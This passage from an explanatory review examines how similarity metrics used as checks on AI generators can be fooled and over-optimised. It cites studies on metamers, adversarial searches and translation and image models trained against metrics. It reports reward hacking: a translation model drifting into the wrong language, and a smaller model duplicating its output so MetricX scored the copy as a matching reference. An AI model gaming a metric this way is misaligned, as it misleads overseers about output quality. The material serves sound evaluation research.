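To test the first condition, they added slight noise to a photograph and measured the LPIPS distance between the noisy copy and the original. They then moved the photograph as far as possible towards an unrelated one without exceeding that distance. The resulting pictures look very different from the original and were, on average, about 16 times as far from it in L2 distance as the noisy copy was. A stay-close check based on LPIPS with a threshold loose enough to pass the noisy copy would also pass these pictures.

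For the second condition, they searched for nearly invisible changes that raised the LPIPS distance as much as possible. With the VGG version, an altered photo was on average 3.1 times as far from its original as two different photos in the collection were from each other.

One metric can be both too sensitive and not sensitive enough because a picture can change in a huge number of directions, and LPIPS is far more sensitive to some than to others. Kettunen and colleagues measured how quickly the score rises when a picture changes slightly in different directions. On small pictures, the same amount of change raised the score about 100 million times as much in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one. People's sensitivity is uneven too, but in a different pattern. A search for over-sensitivity looks for changes that raise the score a lot but that people barely notice, and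 a search for over-invariance looks for the opposite.

These tests used only 30 photographs, and Kettunen and colleagues relied on inspection and pixel differences instead of a panel of viewers. But Ghildyal and Liu found something similar using human choices. They took the patch that all five people had rejected and searched for a faint change that would make LPIPS score it as the closer one. They succeeded on 60 percent of the questions that LPIPS had first answered correctly. Unlike the earlier reversals, these make an item score as more similar than it is, which is what someone would need to get past a stay-close check.

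### Metamers

In psychology, "metamers" are things that differ physically but that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same shade of yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to neural networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. They called the resulting picture a model metamer if the network also gave it the same label as the photograph.

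People then saw the metamers briefly and sorted them into 16 categories, so guesses would be right about 6 percent of the time. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people would have recognised the metamers as easily as the photographs. Metamers from early stages of a network were easy to recognise because they looked much like the photographs. Those from the last stages often looked like noise, and people did little better than guess. This held for all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger sets of pictures.

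Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in four networks that, like DINO, had learned without labels. They also tested two speech-recognition networks by asking people to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Metamers from the networks' late stages sounded like noise. A check on synthetic speech that relies on such a network could therefore have the same weakness.

Metamers matter for similarity metrics because a metric can use only the information its network passes on. If a photograph and a patch of noise have identical activations at some stage, any metric that compares pictures at that stage gives them a perfect score, whatever formula it uses. Metrics that compare only the final embedding are the most vulnerable to this. LPIPS also uses earlier layers, where metamers still resemble the original, but the pictures Kettunen and colleagues found show that this doesn't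 fully protect it. Croce and colleagues demonstrated the problem directly by adjusting a plain grey picture to raise its CLIP cosine similarity with a photograph as far as possible. The result was meaningless noise.

A network that resists invisible changes can still have unrecognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers more often when the network had been trained on examples of such changes, but still less often than photographs. Across 26 vision networks, those more resistant to invisible changes tended to have more recognisable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without the training. Among 25 networks that all had it, the correlation was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. A metric that passes a test for over-sensitivity therefore needs a separate test for over-invariance.

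Other networks also usually failed to recognise one network's metamers. How often people recognised a network's metamers correlated closely with how often other networks did. This suggests that many of the differences a network fails to detect are specific to that network, and that a second network would often give a low score to noise that gets a perfect score from the first.

Metamers are evidence that far more pictures would get a nearly perfect score than people would accept, but they don't show how often a plausible but unfaithful picture would get one. The study's task was to recognise objects, so it didn't measure similarity judgments. A generator answering ordinary requests also won't produce noise that matches a photograph's embedding, and a user who received such noise would notice.

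It would also help to know which differences people disregard, but nobody can read out a brain's activations and match them the way Feather and colleagues did with networks. *MAME* describes a method that instead uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### Why one distance can't suit every case

Perhaps these failures only show that current metrics are poor, and a better one would avoid both. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out what such a metric would have to achieve.

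They assume that there is a correct label for every item that people can make sense of, and write O(x) for the label that people give to item x. A distance is aligned with people's labels if items with the same label are always closer together than items with different labels. For every item x, every x₁ with the same label and every x₂ with a different one, it must satisfy

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

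Ordinary distance fails this test even for numbers on a line. Suppose people label every number below 1 "low" and every other number "high", and the reference is 0.9. Then 1.1 is closer to the reference (0.2 away) than 0.5 is (0.4 away), even though 0.5 has the same label as the reference and 1.1 does not.

A check that accepts everything within some radius of the reference can't both accept 0.5 and reject 1.1, because accepting 0.5 requires a radius of at least 0.4 and rejecting 1.1 requires a radius below 0.2. With a radius of 0.1 the check is over-sensitive and blocks 0.5, with a radius of 0.5 it is over-invariant and passes 1.1, and with a radius of 0.3 it makes both errors. The paper's title refers to this trade-off. When a distance is misaligned, moving the radius to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

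Metrics and people can also disagree about photographs, much as they did about the polar bear sentences, where the negation was usually closer to the original than the paraphrase was. Tramèr and colleagues show a picture of a goldfinch and two altered versions. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird. In the other, the picture is covered with random noise so faint that it is hard to see. Both versions have the same L2 distance from the original, so any L2 threshold accepts both or rejects both.

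### An aligned distance is as hard as the task itself

Tramèr and colleagues then prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a program that gives every item its correct label.

The proof works in both directions. With an aligned distance and one example of each label, such as one picture of each digit from 0 to 9, you can label any new picture of a digit correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. The nearest example must have the correct label, because alignment means that items with the same label are always closer than items with different ones.

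If a program labels everything correctly, you can define the distance between two items as 0 if the program gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned, so each problem is easy to solve once you have solved the other.

The line shows what the first half of the proof implies. With 0.2 as the example of "low" and 1.2 as the example of "high", ordinary distance puts 0.9 nearer to 1.2 and wrongly labels it "high". If the numbers run from 0 to 2, ordinary distance becomes aligned once we add 1 to it whenever two numbers lie on opposite sides of the boundary. For example, 0.9 is then 0.4 away from 0.5 and 1.2 away from 1.1. But we can only make this change if we already know where the boundary is, and finding it was the whole task.

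In a similarity check, the label stands for whatever the rule protects. If the rule is that a summary must keep a report's claims, an aligned distance would have to place every faithful rewording closer to the report than any version that changes a claim. A program that could do this could already tell whether claims match, an ability that geometry alone doesn't provide.

Even an aligned distance might not be enough for a check with a fixed threshold. It ranks items correctly by their similarity to each reference, but its values can still be higher for some references than for others.

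### A guarantee about the wrong thing

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only vision task on which researchers had made networks resist large changes. Other researchers had trained one such network and proved that, for at least 87 percent of the test digits, it would still give the original picture's correct label after any alteration that changed no pixel's brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

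The guarantee is useful only if people still see the same digit after a change within that limit. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that altered 100 digits, within the limit, to look like other digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. The team then asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

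| Digits | At least 70% of people agreed on a new label (%) | Network matched people's label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the program | 37 | 63 |
| Altered by hand | 88 | 12 |

The paper's introduction gives the network's agreement with people on the program's digits as 60 percent, but its results section gives 63 percent, which fits the 37 percent of digits whose label changed. The network gave 96 percent of these digits their original label, as expected from the proof. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same even where it should have changed.

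Networks more resistant to small changes were also worse at detecting changes that altered people's labels. With the limit set at 0.3, the program's alterations changed people's label for 21 of 100 digits. An ordinary network matched the new label on a third of these, while a network trained to resist changes of that size matched none. The sample is small, but all five resistant networks in this comparison did worse than the ordinary one at both the 0.3 and 0.4 limits.

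Standard tests had not revealed the problem because their digits are centred and straightened, with few borderline shapes. In this collection, features such as the number of bright pixels predict the label fairly well, even though they have little to do with what makes an 8 an 8. A network can score highly by relying on these features, which may barely change even when the strokes change a lot. Similarity metrics can likewise agree closely with people on a benchmark by using features that only happen to correlate with what people care about.

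### How much the lemma rules out

Under the lemma, a perfect similarity metric is as hard to build as a perfect labelling program. This does not prove that good metrics are impossible, because some labelling tasks are fairly easy.

It also requires correctness on every possible input, but this requirement can be relaxed if a few errors are acceptable. Suppose a distance correctly orders 99 percent of randomly chosen triples of digits, where each triple has a reference, a digit with the same label and a digit with a different label. Labelling a new digit by its nearest example requires nine correct comparisons, one against each wrong label. The chance that at least one fails is at most 9 × 1 percent, so on average the method labels at least 91 percent of digits correctly. An approximate metric therefore requires only an approximate solution to the task. A check that is wrong on one output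 in a hundred may be acceptable under ordinary conditions, but a deliberate search looks for that one percent.

The lemma also assumes that every item has one correct label (or is too garbled to have any). That is reasonable for digits, but many rules for generators concern matters of degree. The artists whose work ChatGPT imitated rated the pastiches from 1 to 10, and that scale has no natural point where imitation begins. The lemma applies only after somebody has chosen a cutoff. Even then, it doesn't cover degrees of likeness on either side of the cutoff, because the distance in the second half of the proof has only two values.

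Replacing pixel distance with a measure closer to human vision partly addresses the trade-off. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed using LPIPS for this purpose in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They altered pictures in seven ways, including faint noise, small warps and shifts in colour, each at three strengths. People saw an original and an altered version for a second each and said whether they were the same. Across the 21 combinations, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance, a higher correlation than for L2 or SSIM. LPIPS gave similar distances to a warp and a colour shift that were equally hard to see, so a single limit could cover both, whereas L2 gave them very different distances.

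Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a network to label pictures correctly despite any change within an LPIPS limit, then tested it on five kinds of change that were not used in training. It labelled 32.5 percent of pictures correctly under all five, compared with 12.3 percent for the best network trained with a limit on pixel distance. A distance closer to human vision evidently reduces the trade-off. But 32.5 percent is still low, and the network labelled only 72.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89.1 percent after ordinary training.

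LPIPS also helps only with rules about visible change. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish changes that people can't see from the wider set of changes that leave a picture's label the same. A sticker on a road sign is easy to see, but the sign still means the same thing. An LPIPS limit tight enough to exclude visible changes would also exclude the sticker, so a check based on that limit would still be too sensitive for a rule about meaning.

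Kettunen and colleagues found pictures that had a tiny LPIPS distance from a photograph but looked nothing like it. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.94, partly because the correlation uses averages for whole groups of pictures, which can hide large errors on single ones. More importantly, Laidlaw and colleagues altered pictures to make a classifier give the wrong label, whereas Kettunen and colleagues searched specifically for pictures on which LPIPS and people disagreed. A strong correlation on changes designed to fool a classifier is therefore little evidence that a metric will agree with people on changes designed to fool the metric itself.

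## What happens when a generator is optimised to score well on the metric?

Developers often use a similarity metric to choose among a generator's drafts or to reward the generator during training. Both practices favour outputs that the metric overrates as well as outputs that are really similar, so the metric's errors can spread through the generator's outputs even without an attacker.

### How much of a winning score is real?

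Suppose a program makes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. As before, the score M is the sum of human judgment G and error ξ. Suppose also that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Because G and ξ vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average, so the winning draft's real similarity averages about 1.77.

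Choosing by score still helped, because a random draft has an average G of 0. But the improvement people would see is half the gain in score, and choosing with a perfect metric would have given a draft with a G of 2.51. In general, the share of the score gain that is real is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). If the error's standard deviation were half that of G, 80 percent of the gain would be real.

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. Suppose instead that one draft in 100 triggers a flaw in the metric that adds a bonus of 10 to 1,000 points, regardless of the draft's real similarity. A draft that triggers the flaw beats every ordinary draft, and the one with the largest bonus wins, so the winner's real similarity is about average.

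| Drafts | Winning score, no flaw | Real similarity, no flaw | Real similarity, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With the flaw, real similarity peaks at about 1.1 with roughly 25 drafts and then falls, while the winning score keeps rising. This is the argument for stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found the same rise and fall in language models optimised against a learned score. People have to rate outputs along the way to know when to stop, because the score doesn't show where the peak is.

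The flaw is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, one whose chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if G and ξ are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of G, then

lim_{t→∞} E[G | G + ξ ≥ t] = E[G]

As the threshold t rises, the outputs that score above it become no better on average than outputs chosen at random. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and G has no upper limit, the average G of those outputs grows without limit.

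It isn't clear which case describes real metrics. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores an open reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) gave to 16,000 texts from a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. That is mildly reassuring, but they measured scores rather than errors. They also think real errors probably depend on quality, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

### Images trained on competing metrics

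Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, tested whether optimising a metric produces pictures that people like. For each of 17 metrics, they started from random noise or a compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels to get the best possible score against the original. The score improved substantially every time, but for many metrics the final picture looked worse than the starting one.

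The researchers then used 11 of the metrics to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small pictures and compressing large ones. Every network first learned to minimise mean absolute error, the average difference between pixel values, and then trained further on its assigned metric. Of the 44 resulting networks, 43 scored better on their assigned metric than the ten other networks trained for the same task.

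Twenty-five people then saw 4,400 pairs of the resulting pictures, each pair beside the original, and picked the better picture in each. Many of the metrics did worse than mean absolute error, the simplest one in the test. MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales, predicts the human ratings in standard datasets far better than pixel error does. But people did not reliably prefer the pictures from networks trained on MS-SSIM for any of the four tasks. LPIPS and the team's own metric, DISTS, did best on every task except removing noise.

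The defects in the pictures matched what each metric leaves out. Optimising for three metrics that rely heavily on the strength of edges produced ripples around the edges. Optimising for another, which reduces a picture to a set of simple statistics, covered the picture with white dots. Some of these defects don't occur in the standard datasets, so a metric's agreement with people on those datasets couldn't have predicted them.

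LPIPS's good result is surprising, because Ghildyal and Liu's search had reversed 88 percent of the correct answers given by the version used here. A likely reason for the difference is that the search could tailor its noise to each picture, whereas a restoration network must use the same weights for every picture, and these networks had already learned a reasonable solution. Training may miss errors that a search can find. These networks were small by current standards, though, and a larger generator might find more of the errors.

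### Translations selected or trained by score

The best evidence on text optimised for a metric comes from translation, where researchers regularly pay people to rate outputs. One common optimisation method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, generates many translations of a sentence, compares each with all the others using the metric, and keeps the one that is most similar to the rest on average.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 versions of each translation. They then used MetricX, a neural metric that estimates the severity of errors from 0 to 25, to select one. The average MetricX score was 0.66, compared with 1.58 for greedy decoding, which writes a single version by always taking the most likely next token. Scores on other neural metrics also improved.

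Human raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By their marks, translations selected with any single neural metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, the translations selected with MetricX were significantly worse. In one passage, a customer reports that a seller hasn't shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. The translation with the best MetricX score reads smoothly, but it has the seller saying that the item isn't in stock.

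Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems often wrote clumsy sentences, so selection improved fluency enough to outweigh the metric's errors. Newer systems already write fluently, so selection has less room to make real improvements. If so, optimising a given metric becomes less useful as generators improve.

The same problem distorted the automatic ranking in a major machine translation competition. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry called Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used a neural metric and a language-model judge as training rewards. The organisers' automatic ranking, which for most languages combined neural metrics and language-model judges, put it first in 15 of 16 language pairs. Human raters put Gemini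 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 pairs and often placed Shy-hunyuan-MT well below it.

The gap was widest for English to Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic rank, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that many metrics don't detect because their input doesn't specify the requested language. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system overall, leading the category for open models of limited size in 10 language pairs, but the automatic ranking had exaggerated its quality. The organisers suggest that the training rewards may explain the discrepancy, but they did not test this. Before the human ratings came in, they had cautioned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic ranks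 might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs.

Training on a score can also make a generator worse. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an open translation model with MetricX as the only reward, which scored each translation against its source. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 percent. The original model already made this error sometimes, so training only had to make it more common. For translations from seven test languages, the score on a version of BLEU, the word-overlap metric, fell from 15.7 to 1.5 out of 100.

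In a preliminary experiment, a much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a human reference, which normally comes right after the translation. The metric therefore treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

Liu and colleagues addressed the first problem, outputs in the wrong language, by using a language detector to give such outputs the lowest possible reward. Their share dropped to 3.96 percent, and the score from a second neural metric, xCOMET, rose above that of the original model. But BLEU was still 12.4, below the original 15.7, because the new model tended to add material that wasn't in the source. Adding a reward for word-by-word matching between the source and the translation raised BLEU to 18.1.

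People confirmed that this last version improved on the original model. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred it in 42 percent of comparisons and the original in 24 percent. For English to Kannada, they preferred it in 51 percent and the original in 10 percent. However, each added reward targeted a failure that the researchers had already seen.

### Why a second metric can share the first one's errors

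A common precaution is to optimise one metric and evaluate the results with another. This reveals only the errors that the two don't share. In the example with 100 drafts and no flaw, the winner scores 3.55, but its real similarity is 1.77. A second metric with independent errors of the same size would give it 1.77 on average, the correct value. If the two metrics' errors correlate at 0.5, the second metric would give it 2.66 on average, and the improvement would appear 50% larger than it is.

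*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) explains why neural translation metrics are likely to share errors. Most use similar networks and are trained on similar human ratings, so they can learn the same biases. Scores from two popular metrics, COMET and BLEURT, correlate at 0.75 across individual translations. Two accurate metrics would also agree, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that they share errors. The human ratings collected by Kovacs and colleagues are stronger evidence, because several neural metrics gave high scores to translations that people thought were worse.

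Pombal and colleagues measured the distortion by having a system translate each English text into Chinese 20 times and using COMET to select one translation. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, and most of the other neural metrics improved too. The score from chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points. In ordinary comparisons, people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95 percent of the time when the gap is that large, but the same gap does not support that conclusion after COMET has been used to select the translations.

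Language-model judges had the same problem. Using the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese-to-English translations raised the average rating it gave them from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their scores on the translation metrics.

Evaluating with a different metric didn't help much either. For comparisons among strong systems, Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's ranking matched people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. COMET scored 0.678 even though one of the systems had used it to select translations, while three other neural metrics scored 0.648 to 0.652. The researchers' own method replaces the inflated COMET score with one predicted from several other metrics' scores, using a relationship learned from translations that no metric had selected. It scored 0.685, only slightly better than COMET.

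Combining metrics during selection has better support. Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 versions with each of several metrics and kept the version with the best average rank. People rated these translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding, a result that selecting with a single metric had not consistently achieved. The combined ranking rejected the translation about the item that wasn't in stock because two other metrics gave it low scores.

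The benefit of averaging metrics depends on how much of their error they share. In the example without the flaw, averaging two metrics with independent errors raises the winner's real similarity from 1.77 to 2.05. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it rises only to 1.90, and averaging any number of such metrics can't raise it above 2.05. Shared error may be why combining five scores did not prevent the inflated ranking of Shy-hunyuan-MT. A reasonably accurate metric of a different kind should therefore help more than another neural metric.

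### Image generators and the penalty for change

Developers also train image generators on scores for how well a picture matches its prompt, such as the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the two. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each such score covers only part of what makes a picture good, so a generator can exploit what the score leaves out. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the result, reward hacking, as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse.

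According to *PAST* (2026), training that gives too much weight to matching the text or to attractiveness can distort objects, remove detail and produce uniform patterns, and the problem remains unresolved. These flaws resemble those in Ding and colleagues' pictures. In an example from *GARDO* (2025), a generator was rewarded when a text-reading program found the requested words in the picture. The generator learned to get high scores, but image quality got worse.

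One remedy is to make the score harder to exploit. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), ordinary training raised HPS v2.1, a score that predicts which images people prefer, but lowered other scores and visual quality. The proposed method instead uses the lowest score found among slightly altered versions of the image. This removes high scores that depend on an exact pattern of faint noise but should preserve those that come from the image's visible content. With this change, all the reported scores improved.

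A more common remedy is to penalise departure from the original model. Training then maximises

E[M] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new generator, π₀ is the original and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), which adds up over all outputs x how much more or less likely the new generator is to produce each one. The idea is that the metric is fairly reliable on the original model's outputs, so the new generator should stay near them.

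Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising a generator for diverging from its original output distribution can fail when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one output in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the metric that adds a million points to its score, and training raises that rate to one in 1,000. The average score rises by 900 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0014, because the other 99.9 percent of outputs come from the same distribution as before. The penalty is therefore tiny, and real quality doesn't improve.

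MetricX scores have an upper limit, which rules out this extreme case, and Liu and colleagues also used a KL penalty. Their model still switched to the wrong language. The penalty was weak (β = 0.01), and a stronger one might have prevented the switch, but it would also have held back real improvements, since those require the generator to change too.

### Retrying or training until an output passes

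Retrying until an output passes a similarity check selects for the check's errors, even though the output only has to pass, not get the best score. Suppose a check passes 95 percent of the outputs that keep a rule and 5 percent of those that break it. Its accuracy is 95 percent on any mixture of the two. But if the generator retries whenever the check blocks a draft, the reliability of the outputs that reach the user depends on how hard the request is.

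| Drafts that keep the rule (%) | Average attempts until one passes | Delivered outputs that break the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 17 | 84 |
| 0 | 20 | 100 |

In the third row, a single attempt would usually end in a block, and only about 5 percent of requests would produce a false pass. With unlimited retries, nearly all of the blocked requests would eventually produce a delivered output, and most of those outputs would break the rule. A limit of three attempts would keep false passes to about 14 percent of these requests. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If a generator keeps repeating the same blocked mistake, retries produce fewer false passes.

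Raising the threshold can lower the average real similarity of the drafts that pass. In the earlier example, one draft in 100 has a flaw that triggers a large bonus. With a threshold of 2, about 11 percent of passing drafts have the flaw, and the average real similarity of all passing drafts is 1.17. With a threshold of 4, ordinary drafts rarely pass, so 81 percent of passing drafts have the flaw, and the average real similarity falls to 0.42.

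Training a generator to pass the check changes what it produces. The 5 percent false-pass rate is an average over the kinds of rule-breaking output the generator produced when the company tested the check. If the check always passes one of those kinds, a generator rewarded for passing can learn to produce it routinely. Nearly all its rule-breaking outputs would then pass, even though the metric and threshold were the same. A statistical guarantee based on the old outputs would no longer apply.

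Rewarding a generator for passing a threshold puts less pressure on the metric than rewarding the highest possible score, because the generator gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. This helps if following the rule is the easiest way to pass, but for Liu and colleagues' model, writing in the wrong language was evidently easier than translating well.

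## How well do similarity checks keep outputs faithful to an original?

A similarity check keeps outputs faithful to an original only if outputs that fail to preserve what matters, such as a text's meaning or a person's face, score below the threshold. The most direct test is to show people outputs that passed the check and ask whether that quality was preserved.

### Rewritten text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier mislabels it, for example by labeling a positive review as negative. The replacements are supposed to preserve the meaning, so TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the embeddings of the old and new words, as well as a minimum similarity for the whole text. Even so, it changed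 a description of a film from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Ten people rated each altered text in a sample on whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

The researchers then used human ratings to find stricter thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity for single words from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum for whole texts at 0.98. The 0.98 figure is based on a different embedding model from the one TextFooler had used, so it isn't comparable with the old threshold. The researchers also added a grammar checker.

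| Texts | Average human rating, old and new thresholds | Classifier fooled, old and new thresholds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |

With stricter thresholds, TextFooler's success rate on two further datasets, which had no human ratings, fell from about 95 percent to 7 and 15 percent. Much of its apparent success had therefore depended on a loose similarity check. However, the stricter thresholds also block some harmless word swaps, so the drop overstates how many of the texts that passed the looser check people would have rejected.

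The 0.98 threshold did little by itself. When Morris and colleagues removed the word threshold but kept the other two constraints, the success rate rose again to between 53 and 87 percent. Comparing words directly worked better because swapping a single word barely changes the embedding of a whole text.

The wording of the question put to raters also matters. Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, raters judged whether each altered text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. They also labelled original and altered film reviews as positive or negative, and the labels matched 92 percent of the time. A review can remain positive after losing much of what it said, so the same output can pass a check on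 sentiment and fail one on meaning.

Similarity thresholds set for swapped words don't suit today's generators, which rewrite whole passages. The polar bear paraphrase had a cosine similarity of at most 0.95 with its original in all nine embedding models Cao tested, so a threshold of 0.98 would have blocked it every time.

More recent studies test what readers learn from a rewritten text. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, had 112 native English speakers read short news passages and answer multiple-choice questions about the original, with the option to say that the passage supported none of the answers. Some people read the original, some read a human editor's simplification, and the rest read a simplification by one of nine programs.

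| Text | Correct answers (%) | "Not supported" (%) | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3 | 12.2 | – |
| Simplified by a human editor | 77.2 | 14.4 | – |
| MUSS, the best program | 76.1 | 13.9 | 0.940 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4 | 15.0 | 0.927 |
| ControlSup, simpler setting | 67.8 | 17.2 | 0.939 |
| Keep It Simple, the worst program | 20.5 | 64.4 | 0.893 |

Agrawal and Carpuat stress that readers marked at least 14 percent of questions as unanswerable even with the best program's version. Readers did the same with the human editor's version, so this figure is not evidence that the program lost more meaning than a person would.

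BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, detected the disastrous program, although that program's score was only 0.034 below ChatGPT's. It was of little use for comparing the other programs. A threshold of 0.935 would pass the average ControlSup text and block the average ChatGPT text, even though readers answered more questions correctly from ChatGPT's texts. With 180 questions per program, that 6.6-point gap in correct answers could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the program with the higher BERTScore.

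Newer language models still change claims when asked only to tidy a text. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

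Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings much further than the students' own revisions had. This is weaker evidence than the example, because a change of tone also moves an embedding. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) instead treats high embedding similarity as a sign that a language model's rewrite kept the meaning. Four of its authors checked 20 pairs of texts and rated them 2.97 out of 3 on average. However, the lowest rating was for texts whose information was "mostly different", so one reversed claim in a long text might not have lowered the rating.

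Medicine has the largest body of human ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies in which language models rewrote scan reports for patients. Clinicians rated the rewrites' accuracy at 4.45 out of 5 on average. About 7.2 percent of the rewrites contained an error and 0.9 percent a clinically significant one, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so current models may make fewer errors.

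Errors this rare are hard for a similarity check to isolate. Suppose a check blocks 90 percent of the rewrites with a significant error and 10 percent of the others, which would be a good result for any metric described so far. Out of 1,000 rewrites, it would block eight of the nine with a significant error, but also 99 others. Only about one in 13 blocked rewrites would have a significant error.

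The errors also involve little text. In *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging*, three of GPT-4's rewrites left out where in the spine the canal had narrowed, which takes only a few characters to state. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, however, found no missing medical information in ChatGPT's rewrites of five kinds of document, and readers answered more comprehension questions correctly with the rewrites than with the originals.

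### Compressed and edited images

Heavy image compression discards information, and a modern decoder fills the gaps with invented detail. *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a picture into a short code, then generates a picture from that code and random noise, so the same code produces a slightly different picture each time. Wherever two of these pictures differ, at least one shows something that wasn't in the original.

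One reason invented detail can score well is that a small error has little effect on an average. Suppose a house number fills 16 by 16 pixels of a 256-by-256 picture, or 1/256 of its area. If the decoder draws the wrong number, a metric that averages over positions might measure a distance of 0.6 there and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.0023. If the decoder instead gets the number right but slightly changes the texture of a lawn that fills half the picture, with a distance of 0.05 there, the average is 0.025. The picture with the wrong number then scores as about ten times closer to the original.

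The other reason is that metrics closer to human vision penalise blur. Suppose the code no longer records whether a pixel was black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. Guessing black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, while grey (0.5) always gives 0.25. A grey smudge therefore scores better on mean squared error, and it shows the viewer that something is missing. People tend to prefer a sharp picture, and LPIPS, the metric that compares a network's activations, tends to score it better too. Switching to a metric that agrees better with people can thus make a decoder more likely to guess.

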